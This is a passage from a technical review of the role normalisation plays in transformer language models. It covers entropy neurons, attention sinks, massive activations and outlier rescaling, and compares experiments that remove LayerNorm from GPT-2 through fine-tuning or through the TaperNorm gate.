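| Neuron inactive | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Neuron active | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For three words, its maximum is 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The neuron has made the prediction less confident without changing how the words rank.

To test this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at various values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher values, the final scale and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes in nearly the opposite direction, and increasing its activation lowered the scale and the entropy. This intervention shows that the neurons can have these effects,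 but not that the model uses them this way on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons on ordinary text and identified the directions they write to. GPT-2 Small's unembedding shrinks anything written in about a dozen directions of the residual stream nearly to zero, even though it maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits and so could use every direction. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these dozen or so directions, which lengthens the residual stream vector with very little direct effect on the logits.

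They then used ablation to measure how much of each neuron's effect passes through the final scale:

1. Replace the neuron's activation with its average, recompute the final scale, and record the absolute change in loss on each token. The mean of these changes is the total effect.
2. Make the same replacement, but divide by the scale from the original run. The mean change in loss is now the direct effect.
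3. Subtract the ratio of direct to total effect from 1. The result is the share of the effect that depends on the change in scale.

In the four-entry example, the direct effect is zero, so 100% of the effect depends on the change in scale. Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, about 80% of the effect depended on the change in scale. This share was also about 80% in Phi-2 and in LLaMA-2 7B, which has RMSNorm and gated MLPs, so the mechanism is not specific to GPT-2's design. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, the share was only 30% to 40%, so most of the effect in those models comes from changing the logits directly.

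It is unclear why the models differ, but dropout may play a part. In a comparison of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, the version with dropout had an unembedding that came closer to ignoring its weakest directions. This would make it easier for entropy neurons to change the normalisation scale with little direct effect on the logits.

It makes sense for a model to have neurons like this because confident mistakes add so much to cross-entropy loss. Lowering the correct token's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the loss on that token by 0.04, while raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3. Stolfo and colleagues found this trade-off in GPT-2 Small. When they kept the strongest entropy neuron from exceeding its average activation, the loss fell slightly where the model's prediction was right and rose where it was confidently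 wrong.

The effect was especially large on repeated text. When a 100-token passage appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy with high confidence. Capping this neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy on the second by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes these predictions much less confident. Part of its input comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict the same continuation. Forcing one of these heads to attend only to the first token substantially lowered the neuron's activation.

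Baroni and colleagues obtained similar results in GPT-2 Medium, where ablating the top three entropy neurons affected entropy disproportionately more than loss. They also found that removing LayerNorm disables these neurons. The ablation evidence is therefore fairly strong, although it covers models of at most 7 billion parameters. Direct logit attribution would miss most of what these neurons do, because it holds the final scale fixed.

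### Counting evidence

The final scale can also make a prediction more confident as evidence accumulates. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (September 2026) trained 45 transformers with LayerNorm and GELU MLPs. Each had two blocks, a 16-entry residual stream and 4,051 parameters.

The training text consisted of groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, was positive or negative with equal probability. Each of the other two, the children, matched the parent's sign with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the type of group. The symbols appeared in random order, so both children sometimes appeared before the model had to predict the parent.

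With a matching probability of 0.8, one positive child makes the parent 4 times as likely to be positive as negative, and two positive children make it 16 times as likely. The correct log-odds (the natural logarithm of this ratio) therefore double from 1.39 to 2.77. But attention in these models approximately averages the two children's vectors, so after attention, the part of the stream that represents which sign the children favour is no larger for two children than for one.

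To find out where the missing strength comes from, Mohammadpour and Franke split the log-odds into two parts. Apart from a constant from the LayerNorm bias, the log-odds equal N/σ, where N is the amount that all the layers have written in the direction separating a positive parent from a negative one, and σ is the final normalisation scale. With subscripts for the number of children seen, the increase is

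$$\frac{N_2/\sigma_2}{N_1/\sigma_1} = \frac{N_2}{N_1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

Most of the increase came from the second factor. The final scale was smaller after two children than after one, which made the log-odds larger.

The scale falls because the symbols' vectors partly cancel. Each vector encodes the symbol's sign and whether the symbol is the parent, the first child or the second child. The three identity components sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. Suppose the sign component has length 1 and the identity component shrinks from length 2 to 1. If the two are perpendicular, the total length falls from 2.24 to 1.41, and the sign component is 58% larger after normalisation, although its length before normalisation is still 1.

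For one type of group in each model, training never included predicting the parent after both children. In those cases the squared scale fell only 67% as much as in the others, and the log-odds less than doubled, when they should have doubled.

The split is exact, but it only describes what happened in the network, without intervening on the scale. In a steering experiment, Mohammadpour and Franke also added the sign direction to the stream after attention. The same addition moved the log-odds further after two children than after one, by a factor close to σ₁/σ₂. This supports their explanation for these models. They caution that the results don't transfer directly to large models, and the far greater width of those models is one reason for doubt.

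### Attention sinks and massive activations

In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues pointed out that many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, and a token that receives this weight is called an attention sink. The likely reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the head has to attend to some token even when no earlier one is relevant. Gurnee and colleagues found that attending to the first token adds little to a head's output. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector that the median head outputs for the first token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the first token is nearly switched off. They also found a neuron that controls how much attention the first token gets. Deleting the neuron's contribution to one head's input reduced that head's attention to the first token and made the head's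 output larger.

Massive activations are individual entries of the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. A common definition, from a 2024 paper by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. Massive activations occur mostly on the first token and on delimiters such as full stops, which are also the usual attention sinks.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 blocks writes the large values, which remain in the stream until the MLP in block 31 writes values of about the same size and opposite sign. For the tokens with these activations, SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged, so each hidden unit is roughly the product of two linear projections of the MLP's input. In the units that matter, the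 two projections are nearly parallel, so their product is close to a square, and an input in one particular direction produces an enormous output. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt, and its vector reliably points in that direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first.

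Normalisation then makes these tokens look almost the same. Two vectors of 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 2 7B, have a cosine similarity close to 0 if their entries are about 1 in size and unrelated to each other. If both also have an entry of 1,000 in the same position, their cosine similarity rises to 0.996, and they are nearly identical after normalisation. Attention heads can therefore learn queries that match this one vector and attend to the sink whatever the first word is.

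This account rests on measurements of trained models, and other studies partly support it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations first appear two layers before attention sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and together with them in Llama. This timing is consistent with massive activations causing the sinks, but the evidence is only correlational. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) altered the activations and found that removing the sinks made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it.

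### Outlier-driven rescaling

Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (January 2026) that very large values matter mainly because they shrink everything else. Suppose an attention head gives two relevant tokens a weight of 0.5 each. If a sink token with a negligible output takes 0.9 of the weight, the relevant tokens get 0.05 each and the head's output becomes ten times smaller. They argue that large coordinates likewise shrink the other coordinates in RMSNorm.

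Residual sinks are fixed coordinates that are large for nearly every token, whereas massive activations affect only a few tokens. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model, coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 on the first token, and coordinate 1423 is also unusually large on most other tokens. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose design includes a learned substitute for attention sinks, has no massive activations but still has residual sinks.

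Suppose a vector has 2,048 entries, all of size 1, so that its root mean square is also 1. If one entry grows to 100, the root mean square rises to 2.4 and every other entry comes out of the division as 0.41. The large entry comes out as 41, but a small learned gain can remove it. Qiu and colleagues give a general bound. If the large entry accounts for a fraction r of the vector's length, and its gain is at most ε times the largest gain γ_max, then

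$$\text{RMS of output} \;\le\; \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1 - r^2 + \varepsilon^2 r^2}$$

In the example, r is 0.91, and with a tiny ε the bound is 0.41 times the largest gain. Trained models do have such small gains. In one model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was a residual sink and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1. This pattern fits the proposal, but the evidence is correlational.

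The main evidence comes from retraining. In their PreAffineRMSNorm, a learned vector λ multiplies the input before normalisation:

$$\text{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

The ordinary gain acts after the division, so it can't affect the root mean square, but λ acts before it and can. If large coordinates serve to raise the root mean square, a model with λ could keep them small in the stream and enlarge them just before normalisation. The results roughly matched this prediction. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640 with no increase in loss. In the 24.6-billion-parameter design, it fell from 1,960 to 988. One entry of λ grew to 7.19, while the ordinary gain for the same coordinate was only 0.06, so the model was still enlarging that coordinate before normalisation and suppressing it afterwards.

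They also tried to suppress the large values by clipping, which caps the size of every entry in the residual stream throughout training. Some of the clipped models had gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by learned factors computed from the input, so a head can output values near zero without a sink. Another variant, GatedNorm, multiplies each entry of the normalised vector by a learned factor between 0 and 1. The results below are for 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens.

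| Design | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 or 10 | – | training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffineRMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

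The failures without gated attention show that the standard design needs its large values to train. But with gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or 0.3% in perplexity. The failures therefore probably have more to do with attention sinks than with residual sinks, and Qiu and colleagues also conclude that attention is the main source of the instability. The evidence that residual sinks help by rescaling is weaker, because the 0.003 difference could partly be chance.

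GatedNorm can adjust each entry separately, so it might lower the loss simply because it is more flexible. Qiu and colleagues therefore also ran a test that is more informative about RMSNorm. They used a gate that multiplies the whole normalised vector by a single number, which is close to what a residual sink does. This gate reduced the residual sinks about as much as GatedNorm did, while the loss stayed near that of the model without the gate. This is what one would expect if the large coordinates had been serving to rescale the vector.

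The account might also explain part of SwiGLU's advantage over other gated MLPs. When Qiu and colleagues replaced SiLU with a sigmoid, whose output never exceeds 1, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300 and the loss rose by 0.011. With gated attention and GatedNorm in place, the sigmoid version had a lower loss than the SiLU version, 1.948 against 1.951.

GatedNorm also helped in two larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both already had gated attention. GatedNorm raised the average benchmark score from 41.7 to 43.1 at 7.4 billion parameters and from 52.7 to 54.8 at 24.6 billion. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why training needs this kind of rescaling.

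### Whether models need massive activations

Sun and colleagues doubt that massive activations are necessary. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the design or training at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token a large share of its attention.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
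|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

The extra RMSNorm removed most of the massive activations but left the attention sinks, while training only on later positions did the reverse. Neither change worsened perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of how current models are built, and that neither requires the other.

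This conflicts with the claim in Qiu and colleagues' title that outlier-driven rescaling is "essential", but the experiments are easier to reconcile. Clipping removes the large values without replacing them, whereas the extra RMSNorm and the gates give the model another way to control the size of its vectors. Models with gates also did well in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Both groups found that large activations mostly disappear when an elementwise tanh function replaces normalisation, which is expected if the effect of large activations depends on a shared divisor. The groups disagree about whether that replacement makes the model worse.

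Another test favours the view that massive activations do something useful. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the output. Training recreated massive activations inside this channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them stronger. This counts against the view that they are a side effect of using one stream for both intermediate work and the final answer, since the protected channel should then have been free of them. The result shows that they are hard to avoid, but a persistent side effect of the training method could produce the same outcome.

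Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest that massive activations matter mainly during training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, the gradients from all of them flow back to it. In Qwen, Llama and GLM models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and in smaller models they trained themselves, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Normalisation can reduce it. If g is the gradient at the output of RMSNorm, the gradient at its input satisfies

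$$\lVert \nabla_x L\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert g\rVert$$

where L is the loss. Making x 20 times longer therefore makes this upper limit 20 times smaller, while the normalised vector passed on to the next layer stays the same.

When models were retrained with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back through the attention sinks, the massive activations largely disappeared but the sinks remained. The same thing happened in a control that changed the gradients but not the forward computation. This control is strong evidence that gradients help create massive activations, because an explanation based only on the forward computation would predict no change.

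*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, October 2026) checked the gradient formula in a 51-million-parameter model by ablating large coordinates one at a time. The gradient at the sink token varied in inverse proportion to the token's root mean square, as the formula suggests. But ablating the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the damping came from many large coordinates together. The normalisation gain on the largest coordinate was also no smaller than on other large ones. These results may not hold for bigger models. Coordinate sizes in the 51-million-parameter model decreased fairly smoothly from largest to smallest, whereas by the end of Pythia 410M's training a few coordinates were far larger than the rest.

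The size of a massive activation seems to depend heavily on the training method. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a point near the peak and found that typical activations kept growing without weight decay but shrank with it. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay in their 7-billion-parameter model, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse, from 10.1 to 10.4. An activation of 12,000 therefore doesn't show that the model needs that much rescaling.

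The gradient explanation doesn't apply to entropy neurons, because ablating them in a trained model reveals their effect on the scale without further training. The explanation is also compatible with massive activations mattering at inference. Qiu and colleagues note that clipping these activations in a trained model often reduces its output to near randomness, even though models with gated attention can train successfully under the same kind of limit. By the end of ordinary training, the attention heads have learned to detect the nearly constant vector that massive activations produce, and clipping changes that vector when the heads can no longer adapt.

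## Turning normalisation layers into fixed linear maps

After folding, a normalisation layer only divides by the normalisation scale. If the scale were constant, this division could be folded away too. Several groups have replaced the scale with a constant and fine-tuned the model until it adapted. The method works on every size of GPT-2, with a small increase in loss. It is less clear what this shows about the original models, because fine-tuning changes them.

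### Freezing the scale

The replacement, which Baroni and colleagues call FakeLN, is

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

FakeLN differs from LayerNorm only in its divisor $\bar\sigma$, which is the average standard deviation over many tokens rather than the token's own. It is a linear surrogate, a fixed linear map (here with a constant term) used in place of a nonlinear layer. If a token's standard deviation is 10% above the average, FakeLN makes its vector 10% longer than LayerNorm would, before adding the bias.

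*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that most token vectors in GPT-2 have similar standard deviations. The exceptions are the first token in the prompt and the end-of-text token, which marks the boundary between documents. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, so dividing it by the average standard deviation leaves it nearly ten times too long.

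When Heimersheim froze the scale in every layer of GPT-2 Small at once, the loss either became NaN or stayed far above 20. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 vocabulary entries would have a loss of 10.8. The trained weights therefore depend on dividing by a scale that varies with the input. However, the loss recovered when Heimersheim froze the layers gradually while fine-tuning the model.

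### The recipe for GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim tried a range of schedules and reported the five that performed best. The best of all went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the intact model for 200 steps on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. Each step uses about 490,000 tokens.
2. Freeze the normalisation before each MLP, one block every 20 steps, starting with the first block.
3. Freeze the normalisation before attention, but only for the queries and keys, again one block every 20 steps.
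4. Do the same for the values, one block every 30 steps.
5. Freeze the final normalisation layer.
6. Until now, first tokens have had a much larger constant of their own, and so have end-of-text tokens where they feed into the values. Withdraw these exceptions and fine-tune a little longer.

GPT-2 normally sends the same normalised vector to the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim split it into two copies because the values were more sensitive to freezing. A plausible reason is that attention weights add up to 1, so a wrong scale in the queries and keys can only redistribute attention, whereas a wrong scale in the values makes the attention output too large or too small by the same factor.

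Most runs took about 1,000 steps, or 500 million tokens, and about two hours on one A100 graphics processor. The best norm-free model (one that computes no per-token normalisation statistics when it runs) had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText. A control with normalisation intact, fine-tuned on the same schedule, reached 2.966. On the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the losses were 2.900 for the norm-free model and 2.850 for the control. Heimersheim also tested both models on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. The norm-free model scored 29.5% and the control 30.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the test isn't very informative for models this small.

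Another schedule froze all 24 normalisation layers inside the blocks in a single step but kept the final normalisation layer and the special constants for longer. The model still worked, but its loss never fell below 3.1.

A rise in loss of 0.05 is small but not negligible. It is equivalent to shrinking the model by about a fifth, according to Heimersheim's rough estimate from scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and computing power. Heimersheim doesn't expect anyone to remove normalisation from a commercial model, and proposed the norm-free GPT-2 as a simpler model for interpretability research.

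### Extending the recipe to GPT-2 XL

The same method made the gradients explode in GPT-2 Large and XL. Baroni and colleagues believe this happened because the frozen constants no longer matched the real scales. Heimersheim had computed the constants in advance from 16 pieces of text, but fine-tuning changes the scales. Baroni and colleagues therefore kept updating each average scale during fine-tuning and fixed it only when they froze the layer.

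They also added a term to the loss that encourages tokens to have similar scales before the final normalisation layer:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma_{\text{token}} - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all tokens, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale of ordinary tokens, excluding first and end-of-text tokens. The scales of those two kinds of token are furthest from $\hat\sigma$, so the penalty mostly pushes them towards the scales of ordinary tokens. Heimersheim's special constants had caused problems. The original code had a bug in how it handled the first position, and even after Baroni and colleagues fixed it, removing the special treatment at the end almost always caused a jump in loss from which the model never recovered.

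GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, so the full schedule freezes 145 normalisation operations in turn: the MLP normalisation, the query and key normalisation, and the value normalisation in each block, then the final normalisation layer. This took 800 steps and about 410 million tokens, compared with 300 steps and 160 million tokens for GPT-2 Small. The larger model needed 2.6 times as much data for 12 times as many parameters. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could freeze the MLP normalisation in every block at once, and likewise the query and key normalisation, but they always had to freeze the value normalisation gradually.

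The table gives the loss for each original model, its fine-tuned control and its norm-free version. The filtered Pile leaves out sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters.

| Model | Test text | Original | Control | Norm-free | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| Small | Filtered Pile | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | +0.065 |
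| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| Medium | Filtered Pile | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | +0.063 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| Large | Filtered Pile | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | +0.009 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |
| XL | Filtered Pile | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | +0.017 |

On OpenWebText, every norm-free model beats its original, but only because it has just been fine-tuned on that kind of text. The fine-tuned controls, which keep normalisation, improve even more. On the filtered Pile, fine-tuning makes the controls worse. The norm-free GPT-2 Large worsens by 0.081 in total and its control by 0.073, so removing normalisation accounts for very little of the decline.

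The OpenWebText gaps correspond to a perplexity about 7% higher for Small, 3% for Medium and XL, and 1% for Large. Baroni and colleagues expected further fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed roughly constant, so they infer that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a rise of only 0.009 for a model of GPT-2 Small's depth with a modified form of attention, but the baseline is the model before 1.3 billion tokens of extra fine-tuning, which probably offset part of the rise.

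### Extreme losses on rare text

On the unfiltered Pile, the norm-free GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, but its median loss is 1.09, only slightly above the original's 1.01. Three sequences out of 10,000 cause the gap in the mean. They contain tabs, form feeds and other characters in combinations that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, and the loss on a single token reaches 5 million. In one of the three, a legal document, the loss stays in the hundreds or thousands for long stretches.

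A loss of 5 million means that the correct token's logit is about 5 million below the highest one. This can't happen in the original GPT-2 XL, because its final LayerNorm puts every token's vector on the same ellipsoid, so the weights limit how large the logits can be. A constant divisor removes that limit, so if an unfamiliar character produces an enormous residual stream vector, the logits become enormous too. The final normalisation layer protects the model against rare inputs, but removing that protection barely changes the average loss on ordinary text.

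### Changes inside the model

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at an early attention layer. In the norm-free version, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, similar to the lengths for other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but the same change occurred in runs without it. A likely reason is that, with a constant divisor, nothing shortens very long vectors before the next layer.

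Attention sinks changed much less. Baroni and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention. The share of such heads fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most sinks can therefore exist without an unusually long first-token vector, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks and massive activations don't require each other. The 55.3% comes from the original model rather than the fine-tuned control, so some of the fall may be unrelated to normalisation.

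Entropy neurons no longer work, because the final normalisation scale is now constant. The three strongest in GPT-2 Medium are still recognisable from their weights, but replacing their activations with averages no longer affects the loss.

The norm-free models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, as if the model were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens instead of 17. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. The July 2025 text gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

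Baroni and colleagues doubt that entropy neurons explain all of the overconfidence, and their results from GPT-2 XL support this doubt. The top three entropy neurons in that model have about a tenth of the effect they have in GPT-2 Small, and they make the model more confident rather than less. Disabling them should therefore have made GPT-2 XL slightly less confident, but its norm-free version was overconfident like the others.

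### Fading out normalisation with a gate

A layer-by-layer schedule is awkward to tune, and it only applies to a model that someone has already trained. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, instead fade out all the layers together, and can do so during the original training. Their layer, TaperNorm, blends RMSNorm with a fixed scaling:

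$$\text{TaperNorm}(x) = g\,\gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma \odot x$$

All TaperNorm layers share a single gate, $g$. It starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and later falls smoothly to 0, leaving only the second term, which an engineer can fold into the next matrix. The second gain, $\tilde\gamma$, starts as a copy of $\gamma$ when the gate begins to fall, and both gains continue to train.

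Each layer has its own constant $c$. Kanavalau and colleagues choose it just before the gate begins to fall, to minimise the squared error between the two terms. If every gain is 1, the best value is the average of RMS(x) divided by the average of RMS(x)². Suppose half the tokens have a root mean square of 1 and the other half have 3. The averages are 2 and 5, so $c$ is 0.4. FakeLN would divide by the average scale of 2, which is the same as multiplying by 0.5. Multiplying by 0.4 brings the shorter vectors to 40% of their normalised length and the longer ones to 120%. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 50% and 150%, and the total squared error is a quarter higher.

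For GPT-2, Kanavalau and colleagues use a version of TaperNorm that also subtracts the mean.

### The special role of the final layer

Kanavalau and colleagues found that the last normalisation layer, just before the unembedding, has an effect on training that the others don't. Let $x$ be the final residual stream vector for some token, and multiply it by a positive number $\alpha$. If a normalisation layer follows, the logits don't change, so neither does the loss $\ell$. The derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is therefore zero, and by the chain rule its value at $\alpha = 1$ is

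$$\langle \nabla_x \ell,\, x\rangle = 0$$

The left-hand side is the radial part of the gradient, the part along $x$. Because it is zero, the gradient does not directly push the final vector to become longer or shorter. The small constant in real normalisation layers makes this very slightly inexact. The model's predictions can still become more confident if training enlarges the gain or the unembedding weights, but not if it lengthens the vector.

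Without the final normalisation, multiplying $x$ by $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$. Write $z_i$ for the logits, $p_i$ for the probabilities and $y$ for the correct token. For cross-entropy loss, the radial part becomes

$$\langle \nabla_x \ell,\, x\rangle = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

This is the probability-weighted average logit minus the correct token's logit. If the correct token has the highest logit by a margin $m$, the result is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$, which is negative, so a step of gradient descent makes the vector longer. For example, if the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first token is correct, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the vector gives logits of (4, 2, 0) and a loss of 0.14, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. Kanavalau and colleagues call this growth logit chasing.

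The theorem applies only when the model already ranks the correct token first. If the third token were correct in the example, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 2.41 to 4.14, so the gradient would shorten the vector. Language models often rank the wrong token first, and the proof doesn't show which effect is larger overall. In the experiments, logits did grow rapidly when the final normalisation was removed without a substitute.

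The substitute is another auxiliary loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,(\text{RMS}(x) - s)^2$$

The target $s$ is fixed at the average scale measured before the gate starts to fall. The gradient of this term shortens vectors that are too long and lengthens those that are too short. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues looks similar but only compares tokens with each other, so it is zero whenever all the scales are equal, however large they are. Logit chasing could therefore be one cause of the overconfidence in their models, although no one has tested this directly.

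### Results with TaperNorm

Kanavalau and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The models were small, with eight blocks, but used RMSNorm and SwiGLU MLPs as current large models do. Each figure in the table is the average validation loss over six runs, except the norm-free figure for 9 million parameters, which leaves out one run that ended with an unusually high loss. The last two columns use the fixed-target loss.

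| Parameters | RMSNorm throughout | Only the final RMSNorm kept | Norm-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

Removing normalisation raises the loss slightly, but by more than the variation between runs, which is typically 0.001 to 0.004. The increase falls from 0.039 to 0.010 as the models grow, though the largest is still tiny, at 30 million parameters. Most of the increase comes from removing the normalisation layers inside the blocks. With the fixed-target loss in place, removing the final normalisation layer as well adds at most 0.008. These models had normalisation early in training, so they don't show that a transformer can learn without it from the beginning.

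Kanavalau and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, reusing Baroni and colleagues' evaluation code and most of their settings. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss is than the fine-tuned control's.

| Model | Test text | Baroni and colleagues, norm-free | TaperNorm, norm-free | TaperNorm, final LayerNorm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | +0.067 | +0.056 | +0.046 |
| Small | Filtered Pile | +0.065 | +0.030 | +0.026 |
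| Medium | OpenWebText | +0.025 | +0.033 | +0.016 |
| Medium | Filtered Pile | +0.063 | +0.047 | +0.021 |
| Large | OpenWebText | +0.014 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| Large | Filtered Pile | +0.009 | −0.026 | −0.016 |
| XL | OpenWebText | +0.025 | +0.051 | +0.035 |
| XL | Filtered Pile | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.002 |

TaperNorm does better on Small and Large, while the results for Medium and XL are mixed. Keeping the final LayerNorm helps in every model except Large. The differences between the methods are often only 0.01 or 0.02, and the GPT-2 results include no measure of variation between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

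The contrast is much clearer on the unfiltered Pile, where the norm-free GPT-2 XL made with TaperNorm has a loss of 2.65 instead of 130. The TaperNorm model is still worse than the control, at 2.47, and the version that keeps its final LayerNorm, at 2.53. Removing normalisation therefore doesn't inevitably cause extreme failures on rare characters. TaperNorm changes both the schedule and the auxiliary loss, so the experiment doesn't show which change prevents these failures.

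Removing the internal layers also makes a model faster. With a 128-token prompt on an H100 graphics processor, the 30-million-parameter model generated 397 tokens per second after folding, up from 336. Across the settings tested, the speed-up was 15% to 18%. An earlier version of the paper reported up to 22%, but that test, unlike ordinary text generation, did not reuse stored results from earlier tokens. Larger models would probably gain less, because the computation needed for matrix multiplication grows faster with width than the computation needed for normalisation.

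### Not needed, or replaced?

In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, they had softened this to "not essential at inference" in a workshop version. In the version for the ICLR conference in April 2026, they limited the claim to the GPT-2 models they tested and added "Small" to the title, making it *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

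The original GPT-2 stops working when constants replace its normalisation scales, so it needs to divide by a scale computed for each token. After fine-tuning on text equal to 1% or less of the original training data, the model has different weights and performs nearly as well without this step. This is strong evidence that GPT-2's performance on ordinary text doesn't require a separate scale for each token, but much weaker evidence that the original model made no use of one.

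Fine-tuning seems to work partly by making normalisation redundant. If all tokens have nearly the same scale, dividing by the average scale gives nearly the same result as dividing by each token's own. Most tokens in GPT-2 already had similar scales, and in the norm-free models the first token did too. On this reading, the other weights learned to keep vectors at a standard length. They learned to do this for text like that in OpenWebText, and in GPT-2 XL they failed badly on a few sequences unlike anything in that dataset.

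A model can lose a particular mechanism with little change in its average loss. Removing normalisation disabled the entropy neurons completely, but GPT-2 Medium's loss on OpenWebText ended only 0.025 above the control's. A researcher who looked only at the loss might have concluded that GPT-2 never used the normalisation scale. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings about a norm-free GPT-2 would carry over to the original.

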